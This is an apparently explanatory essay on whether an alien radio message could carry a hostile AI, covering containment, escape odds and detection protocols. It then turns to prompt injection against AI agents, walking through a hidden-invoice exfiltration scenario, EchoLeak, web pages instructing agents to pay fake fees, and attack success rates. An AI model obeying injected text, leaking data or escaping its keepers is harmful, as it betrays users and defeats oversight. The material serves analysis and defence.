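Carrigan supported the second claim by arguing that even current technology can send large amounts of information between the stars cheaply. Centauri Dreams reports his estimates of about 1 gigabyte for a desktop operating system, 0.05 gigabytes for the effective content of the human genome, and 1 to 10 gigabytes for an education through graduate school. Sending a gigabyte would take about 28 hours at the 10 kilobytes a second in Leech's calculation.

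Nobody knows how large a dangerous AI would have to be. Some commenters take the human genome as a rough upper limit on what a sender must specify, since a human brain grows from it. But a brain also needs years of experience, and an AI sent that compactly would have to learn a great deal after it arrived. Sending a trained model instead, with a trillion weights of one byte each, would take about three years at the same rate. Turchin assumes only 100 bits a second in his main scenario. At that speed, a gigabyte would take two and a half years and the trillion-weight model about 2,500 years.

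A commenter on Matthew Barnett's argument for SETI risk, discussed below, objects that a program is useless if bits go missing, and that the sender doesn't know the receiver's frequency, sampling or weather. Repetition deals with much of this once the receivers have locked on to the signal. Suppose that noise flips each bit 1% of the time, independently in each copy. If the receivers record 15 copies and take the majority value for each bit, the chance of an error in a given bit is

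C(15, 8) × 0.01⁸ ≈ 6 × 10⁻¹³

A gigabyte, or 8 billion bits, then has about a 0.5% chance of containing even one wrong bit. Sending the 15 copies takes 17 days at 10 kilobytes a second, or 38 years at Turchin's slower rate. Noise is therefore a serious problem only if the channel is very slow or very poor.

### Reading it

Turchin's pictures are one way to teach a reader an alien programming language. A commenter on *Could a single alien message destroy us*, a video script that Barnett first drafted, suggests using simple programs instead. The message would begin with the first 50 prime numbers, followed by a short program that finds primes, a few more simple programs in the same language, and finally the AI. The receivers could work out the language from the short programs and then run the AI. The commenter expects that dozens of people would have it running within 12 hours of the message's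 publication.

Programs have an advantage over pictures and prose because receivers can test their interpretation by running the program. If they have misunderstood the language, the prime-finding program will probably fail to produce primes. People have designed messages to aliens on this principle, including CosmicOS, which the reader is meant to understand mainly by running it. *All Your Base Are Belong To Us!* (McConnell, 2021) also considers how including algorithms in a message would affect its comprehension.

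Sceptics reply that people can learn each other's languages because they share a world and can point to things in it. With only a radio signal, there is nothing to point to. Shostak expects a real message to make no more sense to people than a digital television signal would have made to the radio pioneer Guglielmo Marconi.

The closest thing to a test is *A Sign in Space*, an art project that sent a mock alien message from a European spacecraft orbiting Mars to three observatories in May 2023. According to ESA's *Alien signal decoded* (2024), a community of 5,000 volunteers extracted the message from the radio recordings in ten days. Decoding it took until June 2024, when Ken and Keli Chaffin, a father and daughter in the United States, found that it was a picture of five amino acids.

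They found the picture by running the message. DePaulis's *A Sign in Space Message Decoded* quotes them as saying they used a cellular automaton, a grid whose cells change step by step according to a fixed rule. The message supplied the grid's starting pattern. IFLScience's *Alien signal from Mars finally decoded one year on* reports that the process took 6,625 steps.

This episode does not clearly support either side. The designers were human and had human knowledge of chemistry and computing, yet thousands of people failed to solve their message for a year. But they meant it as a puzzle, whereas Turchin's sender would make the message as easy as possible. The episode does show that curious people will run an unknown message through a computation to find out what it contains, though here they chose the rule themselves and it could only produce a pattern on a screen.

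AI could speed up the decoding or make it less reliable. Garrett (2026) notes in *Beyond the Beacon* that machine learning is good at finding structure in unfamiliar radio signals, but interpreting their content is a different problem. A system trained on human language and images might produce a fluent interpretation that reflects its training more than the signal. Garrett considers such mistakes, and people acting on them, more immediate concerns than alien software.

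### Someone willing to run it

Turchin's argument for the fourth claim is mostly about numbers. If *n* people can each run the program, and each does so independently with probability *p*, the chance that at least one of them runs it is

1 − (1 − *p*)ⁿ

If 10,000 people each have a 1 in 1,000 chance of acting on the message, the chance that at least one of them does is more than 99.99%. He thinks curiosity alone might be enough to make someone act, but he also lists several kinds of bait. The message might promise cures, cheap energy, or power over other recipients. It might warn of an enemy and invite Earth to join an alliance, or offer a connection to a galactic internet.

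The promise of power would work especially well if governments distrusted one another, since each would fear that a rival was about to accept. Garrett extends this worry to large companies. Some have the computing power and AI expertise to decode a signal, and a few also have receiving equipment. They have no obligation to tell anyone what they find. A firm might consider even a fragment about energy or computing enormously valuable.

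Someone might also have a good reason to take the risk. Turchin imagines that humanity has only a 1% chance of survival and that an alien AI is as likely to save it as to destroy it. Running the AI would then raise the chance of survival to 50%. The logic is sound, but nobody could know how likely the AI was to save humanity, and a hostile sender would have a reason to exaggerate that chance.

The formula's weak point is its assumption that people decide independently whether to run the program. They would read the same warnings and discuss the same evidence, so a convincing reason for caution might deter nearly all of them at once. But it would still have to deter everyone able to run the program, which is hard if the message is public and a laptop can run it.

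### What the program could do once it ran

A laptop may well not be powerful enough to run the program. One commenter cites the AI researcher Ajeya Cotra's estimates of the computing power that powerful AI would require, and asks why it would matter if someone ran the program on a PC. If it needs a large data centre, the number who could run it falls from tens of thousands of people to perhaps a few dozen organisations. With 20 organisations and the same 1 in 1,000 chance each, the probability that any of them runs it is only 2%. Competition could raise that probability. If each organisation had a 10% chance of giving in to the pressure and running the program, the total would be 88%. This links the fourth and fifth claims, because the more computing power the program needs, the more the risk depends on how a small number of governments and companies behave.

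Turchin bases his claim that a running program could gain power on Eliezer Yudkowsky's and Nick Bostrom's writing about AI that outwits its makers. In his scenario, the AI gets access to the internet, learns about the Earth within days, earns money online and hires people who do not know whom they are working for. Eventually it controls enough machinery to turn the solar system into another transmitter.

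Much of this argument depends on the AI being far more capable than people and able to reach the internet. The AI would also begin with little or no knowledge of human languages or institutions, so Turchin's bait has to persuade people to give it data about the world. Whether an AI could be confined to an isolated computer is a separate dispute, and Hippke and Learned think it would eventually get out. Cooper considers alien AI a far greater risk than an alien virus, but maintains that SETI is not dangerous overall.

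### Why the sender might be hostile

Shostak doubts that advanced aliens would have a motive to threaten humans, since they could do most of what humans could offer more easily themselves. He compares such a threat to modern people threatening Neanderthals with nuclear war to get their cars washed. Turchin answers that the sender need not want anything from humans in particular. A message that makes its receivers send more copies will become common whatever its original purpose. The process might have begun by accident, with a harmless research program that mutated.

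He puts numbers on this. Humanity spends under a million dollars a year on sending messages to aliens, about a hundred-millionth of its resources. A civilisation taken over by a self-copying message would spend a large part of its resources on sending. Turchin concludes that it would produce about 10⁷ times as many signals as a healthy one. If a fraction *f* of civilisations is infected and each sends *k* times as many signals as a healthy one, the infected share of all signals is

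*kf* / (*kf* + 1 − *f*)

If *k* = 10⁷ and there is one infected civilisation for every 10⁷ healthy ones, *kf* is about 1 and the share is one half. The first message anyone found would then be equally likely to come from an infected or a healthy civilisation.

The arithmetic is right, but both inputs are guesses. Turchin bases *k* on the budget of a single young civilisation and assumes that older ones would spend about the same proportion. If healthy civilisations typically sent 10,000 times more than that, the infected share would fall from 50% to about 0.01%. There is no evidence for *f*. If one civilisation in 10¹⁰ were infected, the share would be 0.1%.

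A transmitter with 10⁷ times the power can be detected about 3,000 times farther away, because a signal weakens with the square of distance. If infected civilisations each put their extra effort into one very powerful transmitter, their signals could make up an even larger share of those astronomers detect than Turchin supposes.

More fundamentally, the selection argument assumes that the attack works. Self-copying messages can become common only if other civilisations have already received them, decoded them, run them and lost control. The argument therefore cannot support the other four claims. It shows only that a message is more likely to be an attack if such attacks succeed often enough.

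Each infected civilisation would also have to infect more than one other on average, or the chain would die out. Turchin thinks a civilisation is vulnerable only between building radio telescopes and building its own powerful AI, a period of perhaps a few decades. One commenter puts the gap at under 150 years. If a sender more than 75 light-years away waited to hear a civilisation's first broadcasts, its reply would arrive after even the 150-year window had closed, because the signals have to travel both ways. The sender would instead have to transmit continuously, for perhaps millions of years, to places where nobody was listening yet.

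If many civilisations were sending such signals, astronomers might expect to have noticed. Turchin acknowledges that strong selection could produce many signals from different sources, and that nobody sees them. Barnett accepts that an expanding civilisation could easily make itself heard across great distances. He argues that the risk could remain if the sender makes its signal hard to detect, so that only civilisations with powerful computers find it. People who received the code in 1932, when Karl Jansky was studying the first known radio waves from space, would have had decades to examine it before any machine could run it. Barnett concedes that this explanation is hard to believe. It also means that the absence of detected signals could never count against the theory.

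### Signals that arrive before their senders

Barnett's case for a hostile sender uses the economist Robin Hanson's model of "grabby" civilisations, which spread outwards and change the regions they occupy. Such a civilisation would have a reason to send messages only if they arrived well before its ships. If it has expanded at speed *v* for a time *t*, it occupies a sphere of radius *vt*, while its earliest signals fill a sphere of radius *ct*, where *c* is the speed of light. Volume grows with the cube of the radius, so the share of the larger sphere that signals have reached but settlers have not is

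1 − (*v*/*c*)³

| Speed of expansion | Share reached by signals only |
|---|---|
| 50% of light speed | 87.5% |
| 80% | 48.8% |
| 90% | 27.1% |
| 99% | 3.0% |

Barnett gives 28.1% for the third row, but the correct figure is 27.1%, since 1 − 0.9³ = 0.271. If settlers travel at half the speed of light, signals cover eight times the volume that the settlers do, so a malicious message could greatly extend the civilisation's reach. At 99% of light speed, a message would add little. The argument therefore depends heavily on what speed is feasible. Barnett cites calculations by Stuart Armstrong and Anders Sandberg that allow 80% of light speed with fusion rockets, and 99% if a civilisation can launch its probes with electromagnetic guns. Paul Christiano, an AI safety researcher, has argued that nobody understands the physics well enough to be more than 90% confident that speeds above 90% of light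 speed are possible.

The percentages describe a civilisation's surroundings. They don't show whether any such civilisation is near enough for those surroundings to include the Earth. If one is, the region it has settled should look large in the sky unless its structures are hard to see, and astronomers have found no such region. *Warning aliens about the dangerous AI we might create* considers the opposite danger, that a hostile AI built on Earth might spread by radio. It proposes warning other civilisations while humans still control the transmitters.

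### Putting a number on the risk

Barnett estimates a 99% chance that at least one of the objections he considers makes the risk minimal. If none does, he gives a 10 to 20% chance that SETI will directly cause human extinction within the next 1,000 years. Multiplying by the remaining 1% gives

0.01 × 0.10 to 0.01 × 0.20 = 0.1% to 0.2%

He warns that this estimate is "highly non-robust". It depends almost entirely on his 99% confidence in the objections. At 90% confidence, the same method would give 1 to 2%, and at 99.9% it would give 0.01 to 0.02%. No observation or experiment can currently establish which level of confidence is justified.

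Another commenter gave rough odds for decoding, computer compatibility, transmission errors, computing power, the amount of data and people's reaction to a suspicious message. Multiplied together, these give an attack aimed specifically at Earth about a 1 in 100 million chance of success. The commenter thinks an undirected broadcast could not succeed. These figures are no firmer than Barnett's, and the commenter calls them mostly meaningless. Some of the low odds also apply to code that has to run on unfamiliar human computers, a problem Turchin's scenario avoids because the message describes its own computer.

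Turchin seems to have lowered his estimate of the risk. In an earlier version of his paper, *The Risks Connected with Possibility of Finding Alien AI Code During SETI*, he put the risk of extinction at about 1%. In the later version, he writes that the necessary conditions are unlikely to occur together and that "the risk may be regarded as minor", though he still wants precautions because the harm could be total. Hippke and Learned also call the risk very small but not zero, and they strongly encourage people to read any message that arrives.

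## Whether an alien message could be cleaned or contained

To guard against a harmful signal, Carrigan proposed decontaminating it before anyone reads it and analysing it only on isolated computers. Hippke and Learned argue that neither precaution is enough, because nobody can clean a complex message with certainty and no isolated computer would hold an alien AI for ever.

Hippke and Learned argue that simple pictures and plain text, once printed, can do harm only through their meaning. In principle, people could study every message on paper, but a billion steps of decompression would take a person almost 32 years at one step a second without a break. In practice, a computer has to typeset or decompress a complex message, and it may run the sender's code before anyone knows what that code does. Hippke and Learned conclude that a reader who will accept no risk must destroy such a message.

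Working through an alien message on paper is more like running it on a computer than it may seem. *On the Impossibility of Virus Detection*, by the computer scientist David Evans, points out that Alan Turing's original model of a computer was a person calculating with pencil and paper. Someone who works through alien instructions by hand is therefore running the program. This is fairly safe because the person is slow, sees every step and can stop, and because the paper has no network connection. A computer can share some of those properties.

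Carrigan wanted to use isolated computers for messages that people cannot work through by hand. Hippke and Learned imagine an extreme version, in which a message offers a galactic library in the form of an AI. A small government group runs it in secret on a computer in a box on the Moon, with remote-controlled fusion bombs ready to destroy it. Hippke and Learned think a sufficiently intelligent AI could still persuade its keepers to let it out. They write that if the chance of escape in any period is above zero, the AI will be free at some point.

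They still encourage people to read any message that arrives, because they think the risk is very small and the possible benefit, such as joining a galactic network, is very large. For them, the question is therefore how much cleaning and containment can reduce the risk, even though neither can guarantee safety.

### What no virus checker can do

Hippke and Learned support their claim about cleaning with examples, but Fred Cohen proved something close to it much earlier. *Cure of Computer Viruses* (1984) showed that no program can always tell correctly whether another program is a virus, meaning a program that infects others with copies of itself.

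If such a checker existed, someone could write a program that runs the checker on the program's own text. The program would do nothing if the checker returned "virus" and infect other programs if it returned "not a virus". Either result would be wrong, so the checker cannot exist.

This program has to include the checker, which an alien sender would not have. Evans gives another proof that does not require a copy of the checker. He adds an instruction to the end of any program *P*, so that a file is infected once *P* has finished. If *P* infects nothing itself, the combined program is a virus only if *P* finishes. A perfect virus checker could therefore also determine which programs finish, and Turing proved in the 1930s that no program can do that in every case. A sender who knew nothing about human software could still put the harmful part of a message after a long calculation whose outcome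 nobody on Earth could predict.

Changing the definition of harm does not make a perfect test for it possible. Under Rice's theorem, no program can decide in every case whether another program will show a given behaviour, unless all programs show it or none do. This rules out a perfect test for whether a program will try to reach the internet, just as it rules out a perfect test for viruses.

Both proofs assume a computer with unlimited memory. A real computer has a finite number of possible states, so a checker could in theory simulate a program until it either stopped or returned to an earlier state, which would show that it repeats forever. Evans considers a machine with 16 kilobytes of memory, which has 2¹³¹⁰⁷² possible states, so many that nobody could wait for such a check to finish. He describes this as an 81-digit number, but it has 39,457 digits.

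Cohen also showed that it is possible to write a detector for any particular virus. If a virus always begins with the line 1234567, a computer can refuse to run files that begin that way, but this stops working once the attacker changes the line to 123456. Defenders who have seen many earlier viruses have an advantage, but the recipients of a first alien message would have seen no earlier alien viruses.

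### A checker that accepts very little

The proofs apply to a checker that must classify every program correctly, not to one that may reject harmless material. As Evans notes, a detector that flags everything never misses a virus. Such a detector is useless, but it shows that the difficulty lies in avoiding both false alarms and misses at once. Cohen suggested tolerating many false alarms and a few missed viruses. A strict limit on format can avoid misses altogether, because the checker no longer has to look for anything harmful.

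Suppose a laboratory accepts only black-and-white pictures. Its checker counts the bits and confirms that they fill a whole number of sensibly sized rectangles. A very simple program then prints a black dot for every 1 and leaves a gap for every 0. The practice puzzle of 1,902,341 bits would pass as seven pictures of 359 by 757 dots. Every string of the right length is a valid picture, so the checker doesn't need to tell dangerous strings from safe ones. If the bits were a virus, the printer would produce a page of meaningless dots.

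In the abstract of a longer account of computer viruses, Cohen (1984) lists systems "without general interpretation of information", which cannot run arbitrary programs, among the few that could resist viral attack. Cohen thought these systems were of little practical interest because people buy computers to run programs. A laboratory with plenty of time to study one alien message might accept the restriction.

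The laboratory would lose whatever the checker rejected. That would include the galactic library, friendly or not, and much material that nobody could identify, because random noise, compressed data and encrypted data can look almost the same, as Garrett points out. How much the laboratory lost would depend on the sender. Hippke and Learned advise people who write to aliens to send plain text, images and music in simple formats, and never code. A considerate alien might do the same. An encyclopaedia of a million simple pictures is a very large message, but it is no harder to check than one picture. Hippke and Learned use "complex" for both long messages and messages that only a computer can interpret, and the cleaning problem arises with the second kind.

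The laboratory could take some precautions even with a compressed message. It could run the sender's decompression method for a fixed number of steps on a simulated machine that can only produce a string of bits, then pass the string to the picture checker. This would run alien code, as Hippke and Learned warn, but the code would determine only which dots were black. The laboratory would still have to trust its simulator, but that is human software, which people can keep small and test without understanding the message.

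None of this makes the message safe for every reader. The pictures might show a circuit and a program for it, as in Turchin's scenario, and someone who copied the program from the printed page into an ordinary computer would lose the checker's protection. A checker can guarantee that the message controls nothing but ink while the printer is handling it, but it can't control what people do with the page afterwards.

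### Whether escape is inevitable

Hippke and Learned's claim about the box is a claim about probability, and it holds only under a condition they do not state. Let *p*ₙ be the chance that the AI escapes during year *n*, given that it has not escaped before. The chance that it is out by the end of year *N* is

1 − (1 − *p*₁)(1 − *p*₂) … (1 − *p*_N)

As the years pass, the probability that the AI has escaped approaches 100% only if the sum *p*₁ + *p*₂ + *p*₃ + … grows without limit (or if escape is certain in some particular year). Otherwise, the AI may never get out, even though every year carries some risk.

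| Chance of escape in each year | Escaped after 10 years | After 100 years | Ever |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% every year | 9.6% | 63.4% | 100% |
| 1%, then 1/2%, 1/3%, 1/4% and so on | 2.9% | 5.1% | 100% |
| 1%, then half as much each year | 2.0% | 2.0% | 2.0% |

If the risk stays constant, Hippke and Learned are right, and escape is more likely than not within 69 years. If the risk halves every year, the total risk over all time is about 2%. The middle row shows that escape can be certain eventually and still be unimportant. The sum of the yearly risks grows without limit, but so slowly that the chance of escape would take about 7 × 10²⁹ years to reach one half.

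Nobody has measured any of these risks, but the yearly risk would fall if the keepers learned from their mistakes. They could also limit the total risk by ending the experiment. If they ran the AI for one year at a risk of 1%, and then destroyed the computer and every copy of the program, the total risk would be 1%. The box that Hippke and Learned describe includes bombs for this purpose.

The risk of a contained AI getting out could grow with time. Hippke and Learned expect news of the experiment to leak and a movement to form for the AI's release, perhaps with majority support. They doubt a democracy could resist such a majority, and they expect dictatorships to fall eventually. An AI that learned from its keepers might also become harder to contain.

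The number of boxes matters as well. If 20 groups each had a copy of the message and each kept its AI in a box with a total escape risk of 2%, the chance of at least one escape would be

1 − 0.98²⁰ ≈ 33%

This assumes the boxes are independent, which would not be quite true. But it shows that good containment at one laboratory has limited value if the message is public, and SETI researchers have agreed to make it public.

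### The 2026 declaration

Since 1989, the International Academy of Astronautics, a non-governmental body, has published principles for handling a detection. The current version, the *Declaration of Principles Concerning the Conduct of the Search for Extraterrestrial Intelligence* (2026), is dated 1 June and replaces one from 2010.

Under the declaration, the discoverers of a candidate signal should check it thoroughly, ideally with independent observations from several telescopes and more than one organisation. They need not disclose this work while it is going on. Once they and the other investigators agree that the signal is real, they should promptly tell the public, other scientists and the Secretary-General of the United Nations. A peer-reviewed report should follow, containing the data, the analysis and "any detected information content". The data and the analysis code should be available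 to scientists everywhere, with copies in at least two archives in different parts of the world. Nobody should reply until international consultations, through the United Nations and other broadly representative bodies, have reached a conclusion.

The declaration sets no quarantine and has no rule for programs or designs in a message. The nearest thing is a sentence recommending that scientists protect the evidence with "tamper-proof records, and precautionary protocols". The declaration does not define "precautionary protocols", and neither does the September 2025 draft published in *SETI Post-Detection Protocols* (Garrett, Denning and colleagues, 2025), which uses the same phrase. Since the sentence is about protecting evidence, the most likely reading is that the precautions are meant to protect the data from loss or interference. A laboratory that wanted to keep alien code away from its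 network could cite the phrase, but the phrase does not require laboratories to isolate such code.

The declaration is also voluntary. It mostly describes what researchers "should" do and has no penalties, although *How should we handle alien detection in a world of AI* (Cooper, 2026) presents it as a guarantee that disclosure will soon follow verification. It is also unclear how widely the research community has considered the declaration. The International Academy of Astronautics (2026) states in its press release that the update involved more than 350 researchers and practitioners. Garrett and colleagues report that over 350 people received an invitation to comment on the August 2025 draft, and 30 sent comments on its wording. Over 70% of those who rated the draft gave it 8 or more out of 10.

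### Content that nobody can take back

Michael Garrett chairs the Academy's SETI committee and led the group that prepared the declaration. His 2026 paper examines information-rich signals whose content might be valuable or dangerous, which the declaration treats only briefly. The declaration's openness is easy to apply to a beacon, because a beacon contains nothing that anyone could exploit. People may have to decide whether to release an information-rich message before they understand it, and nobody can recall it once it has been copied widely.

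Garrett expects companies as well as governments to compete to decode such a signal, and neither is a party to the declaration. A race to decode would reward speed over care, give competitors a reason to hide their methods, and encourage people to act on unchecked interpretations. He also lists the more speculative danger that someone might execute instructions without understanding them. He cites McConnell's suggestion that a message might carry software comparable to a large language model, which would be valuable but unpredictable when run.

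He regards Hippke and Learned's paper as the strongest statement of the worry, but he thinks the worry calls for a more measured response than leaving a message unread. He thinks openness should remain the default because secrecy is riskier than disclosure.

This default conflicts somewhat with the point about irreversible release. Publication can be delayed but not undone, so people who expect to learn more have a reason to wait. Garrett answers that they will rarely have the choice. Astronomers may recognise content only gradually, first noticing structure in a signal, then extracting symbols, and much later working out what they mean. Long before that, other observatories will have needed the signal's position and frequency to confirm that it is real. News may also leak. The press learned of blc1, a candidate signal that turned out to be interference, while astronomers were still analysing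 it.

Garrett therefore looks for guidance on how to recognise when a signal has content and how to announce it. He asks whether scientists should separate the decision to confirm a signal from the decision about how to handle its content, and suggests learning from the rules for biological research that could be used for both medicine and weapons. He does not propose specific measures.

### Guarding telescopes or sharing data

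An earlier dispute about secrecy concerned rivalry between countries more than hostile aliens. *On SETI, International Law, and Realpolitik* (Wisian, 2020) summarises a paper by Ken Wisian, a geophysicist and retired US Air Force major general, and John Traphagan, his colleague at the University of Texas at Austin. They feared that a government might try to monopolise contact with an alien civilisation to gain its technology. Wisian estimated that only a dozen or so facilities in the world could send and receive interstellar messages, few enough for a major power to seize or destroy. Even a mistaken belief that one country was about to gain a decisive advantage could start a war.

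*Geopolitical Implications of a Successful SETI Program* (Wright, Haramia and Swiney, 2022) recommended guarding SETI facilities. The measures included perimeter security, protection for researchers and their families, links with local police, and precautions like those at nuclear power plants or biological weapons laboratories.

Wright and colleagues reply that a monopoly would be very hard to achieve. A large radio telescope is expensive because it can observe in any direction across a huge range of frequencies. Once astronomers know a signal's location and frequency, a much simpler receiver will usually do. They estimate that it would cost between tens of thousands and millions of dollars, and note that engineers could adapt or combine existing satellite dishes. Conversation would also be slow, which would give rival countries plenty of time to build their own receivers. A reply from the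 nearest star would take at least eight years, and one from most SETI targets, which are at least 200 light-years away, would take at least 400 years.

They also think heavy security could cause the conflict it was meant to prevent, since outsiders might take new fences and restricted data as signs of a discovery. Jason Wright told Planetary Radio's *The Geopolitics of a Successful SETI Detection* (2022) that radio astronomy as it now exists would not survive being treated like a nuclear facility. He and his colleagues want observatories to publish their raw data as soon as possible, so that a sudden gap would alert everyone else. The only extra security they support is personal protection for the scientists, who might face harassment or attack.

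The two sides agree more than their argument over fences suggests. In his summary, Wisian asks for binding treaties and for international observatories that share data with every partner country and have staff from several countries in the chain of command. These measures would prevent a monopoly by sharing access, which Wright and colleagues also want.

Wright and colleagues have the better case about monopoly, but countries and companies could still compete to exploit the signal. As Garrett observes, they don't need to control it to profit from it. They can record the same data as everyone else and try to be the first to use it. Sharing the message reduces the danger that governments will fight over it, but increases the danger that someone will run a program it contains, because more people can then do so.

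### Turchin's rules

Turchin starts from the danger of the program and recommends nearly the opposite policy. His proposed additions to the version of the principles in force in 2018 conflict with the 2026 declaration at several points.

| Matter | 2026 declaration | Turchin's proposal |
|---|---|---|
| Position of the source | Independent observers need it to confirm the signal | Only the discoverers and a few trustees know it |
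| Content | Goes into the verification report | Nobody publishes it in full or gives it to other institutions |
| Storage | At least two archives, accessible to scientists | No computer with an internet connection |
| Programs and designs | No rule | Nobody runs or builds them |
| Frequency | International protection | A satellite jams it if the message is dangerous |

If a message were dangerous, he would also ban downloading it again and owning equipment that could receive it. He would prefer to postpone SETI until humanity has its own superintelligent AI to act as an antivirus system. Failing that, he suggests concentrating all SETI research in one centre. He concedes that postponement is unlikely and that a more advanced alien AI might defeat the human one.

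The secrecy rules have a practical weakness, to which the arithmetic of the box also applies. Suppose 100 people know where a signal comes from and each has a 1% chance of revealing it in a given year. The chance of a leak within a year is 1 − 0.99¹⁰⁰, or 63%. With only ten people, it takes ten years to reach the same figure. After a leak, receiving the message might be cheap. Turchin himself notes that private dishes one to three metres across could be enough for a strong signal. Wright and colleagues use the low cost of receivers to show that no government could monopolise a signal, but that low cost also makes a signal harder to keep secret.

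Secrecy also conflicts with verification. Hippke and Learned think people might be able to contain a message that arrived once at a single telescope, but not a repeating one that amateurs can pick up. But other observatories cannot check a signal that never repeats, so astronomers would probably never confirm it and might never know that they had anything to contain. If the signal does repeat, confirming it means telling other observatories where to point their telescopes.

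Turchin's ban on running programs or building devices from a message does not depend on secrecy. Scientists could publish the data and still agree not to execute anything in it, or to begin with a strict picture checker. Such an agreement would not stop everyone, and Turchin himself argues that one person in thousands would be enough. It would at least give responsible laboratories and companies a common rule, which they now lack. Garrett reports that researchers have drafted two sets of guidelines to accompany the declaration, one on communicating risk to the public and one, which he co-wrote, on the safety of scientists. He suggests that further guidance could cover how to handle a message's content.

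## How outside text takes command of an AI agent

People could argue about whether to open an alien message before anyone read it, but an email assistant has to read strangers' messages to do its job. Prompt injection exploits this requirement by getting the model to treat a stranger's text as an instruction.

### The email assistant and the invoice

Suppose an office manager has an email assistant with three tools. It can read the manager's mail, search private files and send messages. An attacker emails an invoice that looks ordinary apart from a few lines in tiny white type at the bottom. The lines describe a supposed bookkeeping step, in which whoever handles the invoice finds the customer list and forwards it to an outside address. A successful attack goes like this:

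1. The manager asks the assistant which bills are due this week.
2. The model requests the latest mail, and the software adds the text of each message to the context window. That includes the white lines, because colour makes no difference once the software has extracted the text.
3. The model computes its next tokens from a single sequence that holds the developer's instructions, the manager's request and the attacker's lines.
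4. The model treats the bookkeeping step as part of the job and requests a search for the customer list. The software finds the file and adds it to the context window.
5. The model requests a message to the outside address with the list attached. The request has the right format and the assistant has permission to send mail, so the software sends it.
6. The model tells the manager which bills are due.

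The answer in the last step is correct, so the manager may never notice that anything went wrong. No program has malfunctioned. The manager meant the invoice to determine one line in a list of bills, but it also determined which file left the company and who received it. Choosing one file out of 1,000 takes about 10 bits and choosing one address out of a million takes about 20, so the invoice had about 30 bits of control that nobody meant to give it.

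The attacker needs no access to the assistant and does not have to know when the manager will use it. Anthropic's September 2026 *System Card* for Claude Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1 uses a similar example and points out that the attacker need not choose a victim. The same email can go to a thousand inboxes and may work on every agent that summarises it.

Steps 4 and 5 are the uncertain ones. A model may ignore the attacker's lines or warn the manager about them, and the best current models almost never follow such lines. How often they fail depends on the attacker and the number of attempts the attacker can make.

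### Direct and indirect injection

The programmer Simon Willison named prompt injection in September 2022, by analogy with SQL injection. Most early cases were direct injections, in which a user typed an instruction into a chatbot's text box and it displaced the developer's instructions. *Not What You've Signed Up For*, a 2023 paper by Kai Greshake and colleagues, described indirect injection, in which the instruction arrives in material the model retrieves while working for a user, such as a web page or an email. In these cases the user is usually the victim rather than the attacker.

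Both differ from a jailbreak, in which a user tries to get a model to produce something its developer forbids, such as instructions for making a weapon. The techniques overlap, and researchers often test defences against both.

Developers have had more success against direct injection. TechRepublic's *OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Tests Show Prompt-Injection Gains and Agent Risks* (2026) reports that GPT-5.6 rarely failed against attacks in the chat, but failed more often against those that came through tools and outside content. An agent can treat an attempt to cancel its developer's rules as suspicious in almost any conversation, but it can't treat retrieved text that way because it needs the text to do its work.

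### EchoLeak

Microsoft 365 Copilot is a workplace assistant that can read an employee's emails and any files the employee can open. *EchoLeak* (2025) analyses an attack on it that security researchers at Aim Labs had disclosed. The attacker, an outsider who cannot use Copilot, only sends the employee an email. Later, the employee asks Copilot about something sensitive. Copilot processes the attacker's email while preparing the answer and includes an image in it.

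Copilot specifies the image by a web address that contains the sensitive information in coded form. When the employee's software tries to load the image, it sends that address, including the information, over the network. Security researchers call the attack "zero-click" because the employee does not have to click on anything.

Copilot already had several defences. A classifier looked for injection attempts in incoming text, a filter removed external links and certain other content from the output, and a browser rule allowed images to load only from approved domains. The attack had to get past all of these, which meant routing the image request through an approved domain. Researchers showed that it worked on a product companies were using every day, but it is not known to have been used in a theft.

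In the invoice example, the agent sends out the customer list with its messaging tool. EchoLeak worked without such a tool, because displaying the answer was enough to send the data out. Someone who judged the agent's powers by its list of tools would have missed this ability.

### Traps on the open web

Criminals have begun using the same method. *Indirect Prompt Injection in Web Content Targets AI Agents* (Mascellino, 2026) describes two campaigns that the security company Zscaler found on live websites. In both, the attackers manipulated search rankings so that agents would be more likely to find their pages. They then hid instructions from human visitors, either by moving the text off the edge of the screen or by placing it in the structured data that websites provide for search engines.

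One page imitated the documentation for a Python library. On it, the attackers told any agent working on a programming task that it had to buy a licence key for $3 to fix an error, and explained how to pay them in cryptocurrency. The key was worthless. The attackers also used the site to try to cheat human programmers, who could question why fixing an error required a payment.

The other site imitated DeBank, a service for tracking cryptocurrency holdings. It contained hidden instructions for agents to treat the fake site as authoritative and rank it first. This is close to ordinary fraud, since an agent comparing websites has to let their contents affect its ranking. But the page gained unintended control by dictating the agent's conclusion.

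These were real attacks, although nobody knows how many agents they deceived. To estimate the risk, Zscaler ran its own agent against the sites with 26 language models. Four made the fraudulent payment, including versions of Meta's Llama and Google's Gemini. On the DeBank test, GPT-5.4 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 rated the fake site as legitimate when they had nothing to compare it with. None of the models made that mistake when they also had the genuine site for comparison.

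### A forged click is a different fault

In *AI agent security*, Constantin (2026) describes four attacks on AI agents that researchers published within about ten days in July 2026, and argues that they share one flaw. At least one is better understood as an ordinary software fault, which Manifold Security found in Claude for Chrome, a browser extension that lets Claude work with the pages a user has open. The extension has nine built-in tasks and waits for the user to click before starting one, but it did not check that a person had made the click. Another extension in the same browser could forge a click with six lines of code and make Claude read the user's Gmail, documents and calendar.

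Manifold rated the fault as high severity, and as critical if the user had switched on a mode that lets Claude act without asking. This too was a demonstration, and the attack works only if the victim already has a malicious extension installed. The model receives one of its own built-in tasks and carries it out, so the attack does not depend on the model mistaking data for instructions.

One way to tell the two kinds of fault apart is to ask whether a perfectly discerning model would prevent them. Such a model would stop the invoice attack, because it would detect that the bookkeeping step did not come from the manager. The forged click would still work, because the deception happens in the software before the model reads anything. Programmers can fix that fault completely by checking where the click came from. Another of the July findings concerned an agent's memory, where injected text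 can remain after the conversation that introduced it.

### Success rates in late 2026

A system card is a developer's report on a new model's abilities and risks. The cards that Anthropic and OpenAI published in September 2026 both include results on a benchmark from Gray Swan, a security company that holds public contests in attacking AI agents. Gray Swan developed the benchmark with AI companies and two government bodies, Britain's AI Security Institute and the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation. It kept about 1,800 contest entries that had worked on several models. These attacks try to make an agent do something harmful and irreversible, such as leaking private data, destroying files or moving money.

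| Model | Attacker succeeds within 15 attempts | Reported by |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5.1 | 1.0% | Anthropic |
| Claude Opus 5 | 4.8% | Anthropic |
| Claude Fable 5 | 6.5% | Anthropic |
| GPT-6 Astra | 8.5% | OpenAI |
| Gemini 3.7 Flash | 9.2% | Anthropic |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 27.0% | OpenAI |

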